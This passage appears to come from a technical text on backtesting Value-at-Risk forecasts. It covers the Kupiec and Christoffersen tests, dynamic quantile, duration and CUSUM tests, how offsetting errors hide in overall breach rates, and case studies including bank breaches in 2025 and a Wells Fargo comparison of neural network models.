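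At a 1% breach rate, each model would have had about 73 breaches. The highest count was 21. Each Bayesian network had three, and three of the traditional models had none. All thirteen models were in the green zone, but the Kupiec test rejected them all because they had too few breaches. Gross and colleagues give the test's acceptance range at the 1% significance level as 50 to 94 breaches. (The formula above gives 53 to 95.) None of these rejections was close. Three breaches give an LR of about 121, against a cut-off of 6.63.

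The low counts are mostly due to the design of the backtest. Gross and colleagues multiplied one-day VaR forecasts by √10, or about 3.2, to get ten-day forecasts, then compared these with one-day losses. If losses were normally distributed and the one-day VaR were correct, a breach would require a fall of more than seven standard deviations in a day. The rejections therefore do not show that the one-day forecasts were bad.

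We can learn even less about Bayesian networks from the study. Each VaR came from a window of 1,263 market returns and one return supplied by the network. All three networks had their breaches on the same three days as historical simulation: 27 October 1997, 31 August 1998 and 29 September 2008.

The mismatch is still useful as a test of the traffic light. The VaR forecasts were about three times too high for the losses that Gross and colleagues compared them with, yet every model stayed in the green zone over twenty-nine years of data. More data could not have helped, because any count below the amber zone is green, including zero. Over 7,286 days, the amber zone would start at roughly 87 breaches. Gross and colleagues conclude that the traffic light can show only that breaches are not excessive and is unsuitable for judging a model's accuracy.

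### Bank breaches in 2025

Banks' own VaR breaches cluster in time. Banks had a run of them in April 2025, when President Trump's announcement of new tariffs set off sharp market moves.

In its regulatory disclosure for the second quarter of 2025, JPMorgan Chase reports two breaches of its one-day 1% VaR that quarter and a capital multiplier of 3.5, above the starting value of 3 under the older American rules. According to the Risk.net article *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*, the second breach was the bank's sixth in nine months and led to its first capital add-on in three years. A correct model with independent breaches would have six or more in 250 days 4.1% of the time.

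Yet the bank's 5% VaR, the separate measure it uses to manage risk, had almost exactly the expected number of breaches in 2025. The two measures cover slightly different positions and their records cover different dates, so the results do not contradict each other. But a tester who had seen only the 5% VaR would have found no problem.

Barclays had five breaches in the turmoil and lost its green status for the first time since 2018, according to Risk.net's *Backtesting* page. *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that Deutsche Bank had two breaches in April and ended June with four in its 250-day window, one short of the amber zone. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan each had two breaches in the quarter, which count the same under the traffic light, although Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* puts Goldman's losses on those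 days at $295 million and JPMorgan's at $188 million.

American banks together had 34 VaR breaches in the second quarter of 2025, the most since the 207 of early 2020, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025) puts the number of American banks with their own models at about three dozen. If that number had not changed much, correct 1% VaR forecasts would have produced about 23 breaches across 36 banks over a quarter of 65 trading days. The actual breach rate was about 1.5%.

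An excess of 11 breaches is also weaker evidence than it would be if breaches at different banks were independent. One bad day in the market can cause breaches at many banks at once, so 36 banks over 65 days provide far less information than 2,340 independent trials would.

The quiet quarters were further from the target. From the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, no quarter had more than seven breaches, a rate of at most 0.3%. The quarter before that had 207, a rate of about 9%, and supervisors largely disregarded them because of the pandemic. The combined rate for all seven quarters is roughly 1.5%, which looks like a mild underestimate of risk, although no single quarter had a rate close to that.

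## How errors in different periods cancel in the overall breach rate

Over a long backtest, the breach rate settles close to the average of the daily breach probabilities. If π_t is the probability of a breach on day t, given the information available the day before, that average is

(π_1 + π_2 + … + π_T)/T.

If a 5% VaR forecast is correct, the probability of a breach is 5% in every period. But the average probability is also 5% if it is 1% half the time and 9% the other half, because too many breaches in one period make up for too few in another.

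Suppose that returns are normally distributed with mean zero, and that their standard deviation is 1% on half of the days and 2% on the other half. A forecaster who ignores the difference and reports the same VaR every day, c percent, has a breach rate of 5% if

½[1 − Φ(c)] + ½[1 − Φ(c/2)] = 0.05,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The solution is c ≈ 2.615.

| | Calm days | Turbulent days |
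|---|---|---|
| Correct VaR | 1.645% | 3.290% |
| Constant VaR | 2.615% | 2.615% |
| Breach probability with the constant VaR | 0.45% | 9.5% |
| Expected breaches in 500 such days | 2 | 48 |

The constant VaR is 59% too high on calm days and about 20% too low on turbulent ones. Over 1,000 days it produces the expected 50 breaches, nearly all of them on turbulent days.

The match between the overall breach rate and the expected rate also depends on the mix of days. The same VaR forecasts would have a breach rate of 2.3% if a fifth of the test days were turbulent, and 7.7% if four-fifths were. The shorter a period is, the higher its breach rate can be without changing the overall rate. With an overall rate of 5%, half of the test period can have a rate of at most 10%, since the rate in the other half cannot fall below zero, but a tenth of the test period can have a rate of up to 50%.

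A longer backtest with the same mix does not help the Kupiec test to find the fault. If the number of turbulent days is fixed and breaches are otherwise independent, the variance of the breach count is

Σπ_t(1 − π_t) = Tp(1 − p) − Σ(π_t − p)²,

where p is the average of the π_t. Unequal probabilities make the count *less* variable than it would be under a correct forecast. In the example, the test rejects the constant VaR in about 4.5% of long backtests and the correct VaR in 5%, so the forecaster who is wrong every day passes slightly more often than the one who is right. (Volatility regimes raised the rejection rate in the previous section because the number of turbulent days in a test period varied.)

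A tester who knows which days were calm can detect the errors much more often by testing calm and turbulent days separately. With 125 days of each, the Kupiec test rejects the constant VaR about 98% of the time on the calm days alone and a little more than half the time on the turbulent days alone.

### The Wells Fargo comparison

In January 2024, Ericson and colleagues at Wells Fargo reported errors of this kind in a generative model. They tested fourteen models: two versions of historical simulation, six parametric models (three of them forms of GARCH) and six neural networks. The data were daily changes in the US yield curve, measured as interest rates at nine maturities from three months to thirty years. One dataset contained LIBOR-based rates from 2008 to 2022. The other two contained Treasury yields up to early 2023, starting in 2000 and 2008.

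Each network generated ten days of rate changes at a time from the previous ten. For training, the researchers cut the data into overlapping twenty-day windows and picked 80% of them at random. The remaining windows were not consecutive and might have been too few for a backtest, so the researchers used every eligible date, 3,028 for the LIBOR data. They acknowledge that the backtest is "not strictly out of sample". The networks had already trained on most of the days they were forecasting, whereas historical simulation used only the previous 251 days. This should have helped the networks, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse.

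Historical simulation ranked first on all three yield-curve datasets, followed by a GARCH model with t-distributed shocks (GARCH-t), which allows more extreme returns than the normal distribution. A conditional Wasserstein GAN ranked third and was the best network. It is trained using a measure of how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the generated distribution into the real one. The same models were also the top three on a separate dataset of eight market series, including the S&P 500, oil and the dollar-euro exchange rate.

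This ranking provides little information about VaR performance. It adds up three scores, for the distribution of the generated changes, their autocorrelation and the backtest. Historical simulation beat GARCH-t by 0.69 points on average over the yield-curve datasets, but 0.58 of that came from the distribution score, where reusing real returns is an obvious advantage. Their backtest scores were almost identical (0.543 and 0.542, where lower is better), and the GAN was close behind at 0.557.

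The GAN's problem is much easier to see in the breach rates for the 3-month rate. A breach here is a day when the rate fell below the model's 5% quantile, which would be a VaR breach for a position that loses money when the rate falls.

| Model | First half | Second half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN | 1.6% | 7.7% | about 4.65% |
| GARCH-t | 2.2% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The GAN's overall breach rate in the table is the average of its rates in two halves, split in early 2016. The average is close to 5%, although its forecasts were much too cautious in one half and much too lax in the other. Ericson and colleagues present this as a reminder to examine sub-periods.

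The breach rate may vary even within each half. A sample table in the paper gives 0.022, 0.004 and 0.002 for the GAN in the three two-year periods up to January 2016. The text defines such figures as absolute deviations from 5%, but then the breach rate over those six years would be at least 4%, rather than 1.6%. The figures are more likely to be the breach rates themselves, possibly from a different training run. If so, the GAN's breach rate was 2.2% in the first two years, and it had almost no breaches in the next four.

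The researchers attribute the later failure to the COVID-19 pandemic. The networks' 95% quantile for the change in the 3-month rate became negative during the pandemic, so the forecast probability of a rise was below 5%. The networks' forecasts depend on the last ten days, and the researchers think the forecasts probably broke down when those inputs were large because the training data contained few such episodes. The breakdown is more striking because the data were split randomly, so the training data should have included most of the pandemic windows.

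This explanation probably does not account for the whole 7.7%. A distribution that shifts too far down should cause too many breaches of the upper quantile and fewer of the lower one, but the GAN had about 117 breaches of its lower quantile in the second half, when a correct model would have had about 76. Its quantiles also jumped from day to day throughout the backtest, and this noise may have contributed.

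### Testing the halves separately

The paper does not apply the Kupiec test to these rates, but we can approximate the results. The calculation below uses the paper's rounded rates and assumes independent breaches over 3,028 days, split into two equal halves. The cut-off is 3.84 for each test.

| Model | LR, first half | LR, second half | Sum of halves | LR, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN | 49.6 | 20.1 | 69.7 | 0.8 |
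| GARCH-t | 31.3 | 0.5 | 31.9 | 18.3 |

The GAN passes the overall test easily but fails in both halves. GARCH-t fails the overall test but passes in the second half, and its breach rate is closer to 5% than the GAN's in each half. Someone who saw only the overall test would therefore keep the GAN and discard GARCH-t, although the results for the separate halves favour GARCH-t. GARCH-t is still too cautious in the first half, so neither model is right, but its errors do not cancel because they are in the same direction in both halves.

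The overall statistic can be so much smaller than the sum because it leaves out the difference between the halves. Let ℓ_A(π) and ℓ_B(π) be the logarithms of the likelihood in halves A and B. Let a and b be their breach rates, r the overall rate and p the VaR level. Then

LR_A + LR_B = 2[ℓ_A(a) + ℓ_B(b) − ℓ_A(p) − ℓ_B(p)],

LR_overall = 2[ℓ_A(r) + ℓ_B(r) − ℓ_A(p) − ℓ_B(p)].

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

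LR_A + LR_B = LR_overall + LR_unequal,

where LR_unequal = 2[ℓ_A(a) + ℓ_B(b) − ℓ_A(r) − ℓ_B(r)].

LR_unequal is the likelihood-ratio statistic for testing whether the two halves have the same breach rate, whatever that rate is. It is zero if a = b and positive otherwise. With two sub-periods, its cut-off is also 3.84, and the cut-off for the sum of the two halves' statistics is 5.99. The same split works for k sub-periods, but LR_unequal then has k − 1 degrees of freedom, so its cut-off is higher when k > 2.

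For the GAN, LR_unequal is 68.9, about 99% of the sum. Nearly all the evidence against the model is in the difference between the halves, which the Kupiec test does not measure. For GARCH-t, LR_unequal is 13.6, and the Kupiec test captures more than half of the evidence.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because clustered breaches inflate all these statistics. But clustering would have to multiply the variance of the breach count by more than five to bring the GAN's second-half statistic of 20.1 below the cut-off, and by about 18 to bring LR_unequal below its cut-off. The factor was 1.38 in the previous section's example of clustering. Long volatility regimes can produce larger factors, but then the breach probability is changing over time, which is itself a fault in the forecasts.

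Splitting the record in half reveals errors only if they differ between the halves. If calm and turbulent markets alternate every month, a constant VaR can have a breach rate of 5% in each half, and LR_unequal will be near zero. Shorter sub-periods would reveal the problem, but each would contain fewer breaches. The tester should choose the dates in advance, because someone who tries many splits will eventually find one that looks bad.

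### The study's summary score

Ericson and colleagues were aware of the cancellation problem and designed their backtest score to address it. The score uses u-values as well as breach rates. A u-value is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the realised outcome, so if the forecasts are right, u-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each maturity and each two-year sub-period, calculate the absolute difference between the actual and the expected breach rate at six quantiles (2.5%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%). Also calculate the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the u-values are uniform.
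2. Take the median of each figure across the sub-periods.
3. Average the results for one-day and ten-day forecasts.
4. Take the median across maturities.
5. Add up the six differences, add one minus the p-value, and divide by two.

Taking absolute differences in step 1 prevents the errors from cancelling. The GAN's errors of −3.4 and +2.7 percentage points in the two halves average −0.35 points, but their absolute values average 3.05. The absolute average for GARCH-t is 1.6, so this measure ranks the two models correctly.

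Taking the median across periods can still hide a bad period. The LIBOR backtest covers about six two-year periods. Suppose one model has a breach rate of 6% in all six, while another has 6% in five and 20% in the last. Both have a median difference of one point, and the second model's median would stay the same if its rate were 20% in two periods. The bad period would raise the mean difference, and the maximum would show how large the difference was in that period.

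The median across maturities can also hide the models' worst results. The u-values were closer to uniform at longer maturities, and the 3-month rate is only one of the nine maturities. If a model failed badly on the four shortest, its median score could still come from a maturity it handled well.

Step 5 has a different problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values for the yield-curve data were mostly close to zero, so nearly every model got about 0.5 points from this part of the score, however far its u-values were from uniform. This leaves six of the seven models in the main results with similar average scores, between 0.542 and 0.580. If the p-values were all zero, we can recover the six differences by doubling the score and subtracting one. On that assumption, they add up to 8.4 points for GARCH-t and 11.4 for the Wasserstein GAN, so the GAN's errors are over a third larger although its score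 is only 3% higher.

The score also doesn't depend on the order of the u-values. This may have helped historical simulation on the researchers' data simulated from a GARCH process with normal shocks. GARCH-t had essentially the right form for those data, yet its average backtest score was worse than historical simulation's (0.489 against 0.416). The researchers attribute historical simulation's overall lead on these data to noise in the estimated GARCH parameters. But raising the VaR at the right time also does little to improve a score that counts outcomes regardless of when they occur. The researchers describe their way of combining the measures as "somewhat ad hoc and arbitrary", and small differences in the score are not a reliable sign of differences in the quality of the VaR.

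### A crisis at the end of the test period

A bad period can also be hard to see in the overall rate even when no errors cancel. *Modelling of dependence in high-dimensional financial time series by cluster-derived canonical vines* (Walsh-Jones, Jones and Reisinger, 2014) backtested a model of 62 American shares with an equal amount invested in each. The model can simulate joint returns for all the shares using a vine copula, which describes how a large set of variables moves together by combining simpler descriptions of pairs. The researchers refitted the model every day to the previous 150 daily returns.

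The 5% VaR had 70 breaches in the 850 days up to 18 December 2008, a rate of 8.2%, and the Kupiec test rejected it with LR = 15.8. Walsh-Jones and colleagues also report a breach rate of 6.8%, with LR = 4.6, when they exclude the last 100 days, which they describe as the beginning of the financial crisis. The first 750 days therefore had 51 breaches and the last 100 had 19.

| Period | Days | Breaches | Breach rate | LR |
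|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 750 | 51 | 6.8% | 4.6 |
| Start of the crisis | 100 | 19 | 19% | 24.9 |
| Whole backtest | 850 | 70 | 8.2% | 15.8 |

LR_unequal is 13.7, so the breach rate clearly changed between the two periods. The VaR was too low in both, so the errors did not cancel and the overall test detected the fault. But the overall breach rate of 8.2% describes the model poorly, because losses exceeded its VaR on nearly one day in five during the crisis.

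The overall test might easily have missed the failure in the last 100 days. Over 850 days, the Kupiec test accepts up to 55 breaches. If the model had produced 36 breaches in the first 750 days, about as many as a correct VaR would, it would have passed despite the 19 breaches at the end. A backtest that stopped 100 days earlier would have included none of those 19 breaches.

The researchers also tested the model on the data they had used to fit it. It had 50 breaches and passed, with a p-value of 0.25. Those data included the crisis, so the result shows that the model could describe the whole period's losses afterwards, which is much easier than forecasting them.

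### Why the errors change over time

The simplest cause of these offsetting errors is a forecast that ignores current volatility, like the constant VaR in the example. Fitting the overall distribution more accurately cannot remove them, because 2.615% is already the correct quantile of the two kinds of day combined.

A forecaster can also react too slowly to changes in volatility, as historical simulation with a 250-day window does. If volatility jumps from 1% to 2% after a long calm period, then, ignoring sampling noise, the VaR on the first turbulent day is still 1.645% and the breach probability is 20.5%. After 125 days, half of the window is turbulent, so the VaR is 2.615% and the breach probability is 9.5%. The breach probability returns to 5% only once the whole window is turbulent. If volatility then drops back to 1%, the breach probability falls to 0.05%, is still only 0.45% after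 125 days and returns to 5% after 250.

The average breach rate is 10.8% in the 250 days after volatility rises and 1.1% in the 250 days after it falls. Together, that is about 30 breaches in 500 days, or 6%, which passes the Kupiec test. A model that adjusts slowly to changes in volatility produces too many breaches after a rise and too few after a fall, so the errors offset each other in the overall rate.

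Escanciano and Pei (2012), in *Pitfalls in Backtesting Historical Simulation VaR Models*, proved more generally that the test of the overall breach rate is always inconsistent for historical simulation, meaning that its power does not approach 100% as the backtest gets longer. In large samples the power can even be lower than the significance level, as it was for the constant VaR. Intuitively, over a long record, the newest day in each window should be among the window's worst 5% about 5% of the time, like any other day, whether or not the method reacts to volatility in time.

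Escanciano and Pei's result also covers filtered historical simulation, so adjusting past returns for volatility does not make the test reliable. In an application to three American stocks, they found that the capital multipliers regulators derived from breach counts were too low for the same reason.

Slow adaptation fits Danielsson's results for the S&P 500. Historical simulation had a coverage statistic of 0.05 for 1998–2006, which is almost perfect, but 24.9 for 1998–2009, which includes the financial crisis. GARCH also failed over the longer period, with a statistic of 16.9, so faster adaptation did not fully protect it. However, in a later comparison, most of historical simulation's breaches came at the height of the crisis, while GARCH's were spread more evenly.

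The vine-copula model probably had this problem too. It assumed constant volatility within each 150-day window, so a few very volatile days in September 2008 could raise the VaR only gradually. Another version, which grouped the shares by industry but used the same window and volatility assumption, also had 70 breaches. This suggests that the way the models linked the shares was not the main problem.

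The third cause is market conditions unlike those in the training data. A model may react to new information immediately but wrongly, as the Wells Fargo networks seem to have done in the pandemic. GARCH's formula raises the forecast variance even after a move larger than any in its data, but a neural network has to learn this response from examples. If it has few examples, its VaR may be too high or too low, and its whole forecast distribution may shift in the wrong direction.

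Giving the networks more history did not solve the problem. When Ericson and colleagues increased the input from ten days to a year, the Wasserstein GAN's backtest score on the LIBOR data worsened from 0.565 to 1.573. Under the score's formula, a score of 1.573 means that the breach rates missed their targets by at least 36 percentage points on average. A longer input gives a network more information about the recent past, but it also requires more parameters and adds no new crises to the training data.

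The record of breaches often isn't enough to identify which of these causes is responsible. A run of breaches at the start of a crisis could come from a constant VaR, a rolling window that adapts slowly, or a network that forecasts poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Plotting the VaR forecasts against the returns can help distinguish them. A constant VaR stays flat, a slow window's VaR climbs for months after the market has moved, and a network's forecast may jump immediately to an implausible level. The remedies also differ, because a slow window eventually catches up by itself, while a network can repeat its error in the next crisis if it is never retrained.

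## Tests of when breaches occur

A tester can check when breaches occur without any new statistics by splitting the record into sub-periods and applying the Kupiec test to each. How much the results mean depends on how the tester chose the sub-periods.

### Valid and invalid splits

If a 5% VaR forecast is correct, any group of days the tester could have picked in advance should have a breach rate near 5%.

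Calendar years meet this condition if the tester chooses them before looking at the record. But a year can contain both calm and turbulent months, and too few breaches in the calm months can offset too many in the turbulent ones.

Splitting the days by recent volatility tests for the fault more directly. In the example with daily volatilities of 1% and 2%, the tester could call a day turbulent if the standard deviation of the previous 20 returns is above 1.5%. This rule uses only earlier returns, so a correct forecast has a breach probability of 5% in both groups. The tester can also sort days by the VaR forecast, since it is made before the loss is known.

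Sorting days by a volatility measure that includes the day's own return is a mistake, because every breach is a large move. Suppose volatility never changes, returns are normally distributed and the 95% VaR is exactly right. If the tester sorts days by the size of the move, half of the top tenth will be breaches and the other nine-tenths will contain none. Sorting whole months reduces this effect but does not remove it. With 21 trading days a month, the correct forecast will have a breach rate of about 7% in the more volatile half of the months and 3% in the calmer half, or roughly 35 breaches against 15 over 1,000 days. The statistic for a difference between two sub-periods, LR_unequal, is then nearly 9, and the tester wrongly rejects the model.

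The bias is small if the sub-periods are long and their volatilities differ a lot. Herrig (2023), in *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks*, tested neural networks on three stock indices, with 2017–2018 as the calm period and 2021–2022 as the turbulent one. A few more or fewer breaches would hardly have changed either label.

The tester can also estimate the dates from the returns. *High-dimensional GARCH process segmentation with an application to Value-at-Risk* (Cho and Korkas, 2018) presents a method for finding the dates on which volatilities or correlations changed in a large set of assets. This stops the tester from choosing dates to suit the breaches. But the large losses that cause breaches also help determine where a turbulent segment begins, so even a correct forecast will tend to have too many breaches in the segment's first days.

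The least reliable split is one that the tester chooses after seeing where the breaches fall. If the tester tries every date in the middle 70% of a long record as the split point and keeps the one with the largest LR_unequal, that value will exceed the usual cut-off of 3.84 more than 30% of the time, even when every forecast is correct.

### Several tests at once

Even valid splits have a price. If a tester runs seven independent tests at the 5% significance level, a correct model fails at least one of them with probability

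1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%.

A correct model has about a 35% chance of failing at least one of seven Kupiec tests on 250 days each, because each test has an exact false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Each test also has less data than a single test on all seven years, so it is less likely to detect a faulty model. A model whose true breach probability is 7.7% fails the test in any one year 46% of the time, but would fail the seven-year test more than 99% of the time.

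The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With seven tests, each uses a level of 0.71%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the tests are dependent. The cut-off for LR rises from 3.84 to 7.24, so over 250 days a 5% VaR passes with 5 to 22 breaches instead of 7 to 19. The power to detect a true breach probability of 7.7% falls from 46% to about 22%.

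False-discovery corrections are less strict because they limit the expected share of false alarms among the rejections, not the chance of having any. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k/m. It then rejects the k models or periods with the smallest p-values. For example, if seven p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.041, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80, the tester would reject four without a correction and only the first with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg rejects three, because 0.020 is below 5% × 3/7 = 0.021 and no later p-value meets its own limit. The procedure suits a bank that screens hundreds of portfolios and can investigate a few false alarms. Bonferroni is more suitable for testing one model over seven years when a single bad year would disqualify it.

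If the tester only wants to know whether something is wrong somewhere, adding up the seven LR values is often better than either correction. With a cut-off of 14.07 for the sum, this single test has a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

### Reporting the best of many models

A researcher can also train the same neural network from twenty different random starting points, known as seeds, and report only the one that passes. This is another way of tuning on the test period, and a Bonferroni correction cannot fix it.

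A Bonferroni correction would make this worse. It sets a stricter cut-off to prevent false rejections, but the danger here is a false pass, and a stricter cut-off lets more bad models pass. The researcher should either choose the seed on earlier data and test it once on new data, or report the results for all seeds. Bonferroni does apply if the claim is that the best of twenty models beats a benchmark, because a rejection would then support the claim.

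### Christoffersen's test

Peter Christoffersen's *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998) introduced a test of whether a breach is more likely on the day after a breach than on other days. The test does not require splitting the data into sub-periods.

The tester sorts each pair of consecutive days into four groups. Let n₁₁ be the number of breaches that follow a breach, n₁₀ the number of quiet days that follow a breach, n₀₁ the number of breaches that follow a quiet day, and n₀₀ the number of quiet days that follow a quiet day. In Danielsson's ten-day record (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), these are 0, 3, 2 and 4. The estimated breach probabilities are

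after a breach: π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁),

after a quiet day: π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁).

The independence statistic compares the likelihood with these two probabilities to the likelihood with one common probability π, the share of breaches among all the pairs' second days:

LR_ind = 2[n₁₁ ln(π₁₁/π) + n₁₀ ln((1 − π₁₁)/(1 − π)) + n₀₁ ln(π₀₁/π) + n₀₀ ln((1 − π₀₁)/(1 − π))].

The independence test has a cut-off of 3.84. Adding Kupiec's LR to its statistic gives the joint statistic LR_cc, which tests the breach rate and independence together and has a cut-off of 5.99. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) recommends both the Kupiec test and the joint test for conditional forecasts, since their breaches should occur at the right rate and be independent.

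A model can pass the joint test but fail the independence test. When Alswaidan and colleagues refitted their hidden Markov model every quarter, its 1% VaR had six breaches in 572 days, almost exactly the expected number. LR_ind was 3.97, just above its cut-off, but they report only that the model passed the joint test, with LR_cc = 3.98. The LR_ind value is little evidence for or against independence, because with six breaches, one pair on consecutive days is enough to produce it.

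### Long volatility regimes

Christoffersen's test is much weaker against slow changes in the breach probability. Consider again the forecaster who reports the same VaR in calm and turbulent markets, with breach probabilities of 0.45% and 9.5%. Suppose that a backtest contains 500 calm days followed by 500 turbulent ones. A breach is then probably in the turbulent half, so the probability of another the next day is

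(0.0045² + 0.0955²)/(0.0045 + 0.0955) = 9.1%.

A breach is nearly twice as likely the day after another breach as it is after a quiet day, when the probability is 4.8%. But the higher probability has to be estimated from only about 50 breaches. A typical record has four or five pairs of consecutive breaches, compared with 2.5 for a correct forecast.

With 50 breaches and five pairs of breaches on consecutive days, LR_ind is 2.2 and the forecaster passes Christoffersen's test. The test would detect the fault in fewer than a third of 1,000-day backtests. The two halves have about 2 and 48 breaches, and comparing them directly gives an LR_unequal of 55. Both tests use the same ones and zeros, but Christoffersen's relates each day only to the day before, while the comparison of halves uses the breach probability staying high for 500 days.

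### Published power figures

Alswaidan and colleagues estimated the power of these tests for their 572-day test period by simulating 5,000 records for each case. The table shows rejection rates at the 5% significance level, where ρ is the correlation between breach indicators on consecutive days.

| ρ | Breach probability after a breach (5% VaR) | Kupiec, 5% VaR | Independence, 5% VaR | Joint, 5% VaR | Joint, 1% VaR |
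|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 9.8% | 5.3% | 18.8% | 15.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.10 | 14.5% | 6.1% | 46.2% | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| 0.20 | 24% | 9.4% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 42.6% |
| 0.50 | 52.5% | 24.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 81.5% |

The joint test is good at detecting strong clustering in the breaches of a 5% VaR but much worse for a 1% VaR, which would have fewer than six breaches in the same period. The paper's 5% VaR passed the joint test with a p-value of 0.49, which is good evidence against a correlation of 0.2 between breaches but weak evidence against 0.1.

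The simulation also favours Christoffersen's test, because each day's breach probability depended only on whether there was a breach the day before, the pattern the test is designed to detect. The constant VaR with long regimes has a ρ of only 0.044, close to the value in the second row of the table, even though its breach probability is wrong every day.

### The dynamic quantile test

Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli proposed a more flexible test in their 2004 paper on CAViaR, a family of VaR models. If the forecasts are correct, nothing known the day before should help to predict a breach. The dynamic quantile test checks this with a regression. Alswaidan and colleagues use the common version with four lags:

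I_t − p = β₀ + β₁(I_(t−1) − p) + … + β₄(I_(t−4) − p) + β₅VaR_t + error.

Here p is the VaR level. If the forecasts are correct, all six coefficients are zero. The test combines them into one statistic with a cut-off of 12.59.

β₀ picks up a wrong average breach rate, and β₁ to β₄ pick up clustering over several days. β₅ shows whether breaches are more common when the VaR is high or when it is low. A forecaster who underreacts to volatility tends to have more breaches when the VaR is high. If the VaR contains random noise, breaches are more common when it happens to be low.

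When a generative model estimates VaR from 100 fresh samples a day, the sampling noise does not show up in the sequence of breaches and non-breaches alone. A large-sample approximation suggests that, if volatility is constant, the dynamic quantile test should detect this noise in about two-thirds of 1,000-day backtests. Changing volatility would make the noise harder to detect, because most of the movement in the VaR would then reflect real changes in risk.

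For the constant VaR with long regimes, β₅ does not help because the forecast never changes. The four lags still help, and the test would detect the fault in a little under half of 1,000-day backtests. The tester can also add any variable known the day before. With an estimate of recent volatility that reliably separates calm from turbulent days, about 300 days would give 80% power.

The choice of variables in a backtest can decide whether a model passes. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares VaR backtests by the information they use. In one application, it tests whether 1% VaR forecasts for S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022 were correct given only their own values. Historical simulation passed, with a p-value of 0.32, while GARCH and a model using intraday prices both failed, even though historical simulation had the worst quantile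 score of the three. Historical simulation follows the market so slowly that its forecast carries little information about current volatility, so a test that uses the forecast as its only variable has little chance of detecting that it is out of date.

Adding variables to a test also adds coefficients to estimate, often from very few breaches. Alswaidan and colleagues found that the 1% VaR from an 18-regime version of their model failed the dynamic quantile test (p = 0.017) but passed Christoffersen's (p = 0.14). They attribute the difference to the greater power of the dynamic quantile test. That may be right, but there were only nine breaches, and the test's cut-off of 12.59 comes from large-sample theory. They did not simulate how often the test rejects a correct model in samples of this size, so the failure could partly reflect a test that rejects correct models too often.

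### Gaps between breaches

Duration tests use the number of days from one breach to the next. If a 5% VaR is correct, the chance of a breach tomorrow is 5% whether the last one was yesterday or three months ago. The gaps therefore average 20 days and follow a geometric distribution, which is close to an exponential one.

Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier built a test on this property in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: A Duration-Based Approach* (2004). They fit a Weibull distribution to the gaps between breaches. This distribution has an extra parameter, b, and becomes the exponential distribution when b = 1. If b is below 1, a breach becomes less likely as time passes since the last one, which produces many short gaps and a few very long ones. One version of the test checks only whether b = 1, so it tests independence even if the breach rate is wrong. A joint version also checks whether the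 average gap matches the VaR level.

For the constant VaR with long regimes, the gaps between breaches average about ten days in the turbulent half, while the two breaches in the calm half are likely to leave gaps of about 170 days. Under a correct 5% VaR, the chance that a given gap lasts at least 170 days is about 0.02%. A record with 47 gaps averaging ten days and three of about 170 gives a statistic above 15 for the independence version of the test, against a cut-off of 3.84. Christoffersen's earlier test usually misses this fault because it uses only pairs of consecutive days, and the pairs of quiet days that make up a long quiet spell are common under a correct VaR.

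According to *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2016), Christoffersen and Pelletier found that duration tests had considerably better power than the Markov test in many cases. The advantage is smaller if regimes change every few weeks, because there are no very long gaps between breaches. Duration tests also need enough breaches to have gaps to compare, and a 1% VaR has two or three breaches in a typical year, which gives one or two complete gaps.

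### A change at an unknown date

If the tester suspects that a model stopped working at some point but does not know when, a CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum) avoids having to choose a date. It adds up the difference between actual and expected breaches as the backtest proceeds:

C_t = (I₁ − p) + (I₂ − p) + … + (I_t − p).

For a correct forecast, C_t moves randomly around zero. If T is large, the largest absolute value of C_t over T days, divided by √(Tp(1 − p)), exceeds 2.24 about 5% of the time.

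In the 1,000-day example, the constant VaR has about 2 breaches in the first 500 days instead of the expected 25, so C_t falls to −23. Dividing by √47.5 = 6.9 gives −3.3, well past the cut-off. C_t then climbs back to about zero by day 1,000. The Kupiec test effectively uses only this last value, so it does not detect the failure.

A CUSUM test is better at detecting one lasting change than frequent ones. If calm and turbulent markets alternate every 21 days, C_t falls by about one breach in each calm month and rises by about one in each turbulent month, so it never stays far from zero for long.

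The tester can also search for the split date that gives the largest LR_unequal, if the cut-off is raised to account for the search. When the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the record, the cut-off is about 8.7 instead of 3.84. The Wells Fargo GAN's LR_unequal of 68.9 far exceeds this. The vine-copula model's split date was in the last 15% of the record, but its LR_unequal of 13.7 would still be significant, because including such dates raises the cut-off only to about 10.

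Fluctuation tests instead use the breach rate in a moving window, such as the last 250 days, and are based on its largest deviation from the VaR level. They are better suited to detecting a temporary failure, which a CUSUM can dilute with years of good forecasts. The tester can find the cut-off by simulating thousands of records with independent breaches and recording the largest deviation in each.

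*Systemic Risk Surveillance* (2026) uses a moving window to monitor forecasts of CoVaR, a measure of how much one part of the financial system could lose when another is in distress. Monitoring starts once the first window is full. The cut-off for raising an alarm limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, so the supervisor can check every day.

### Checking forecasts every day

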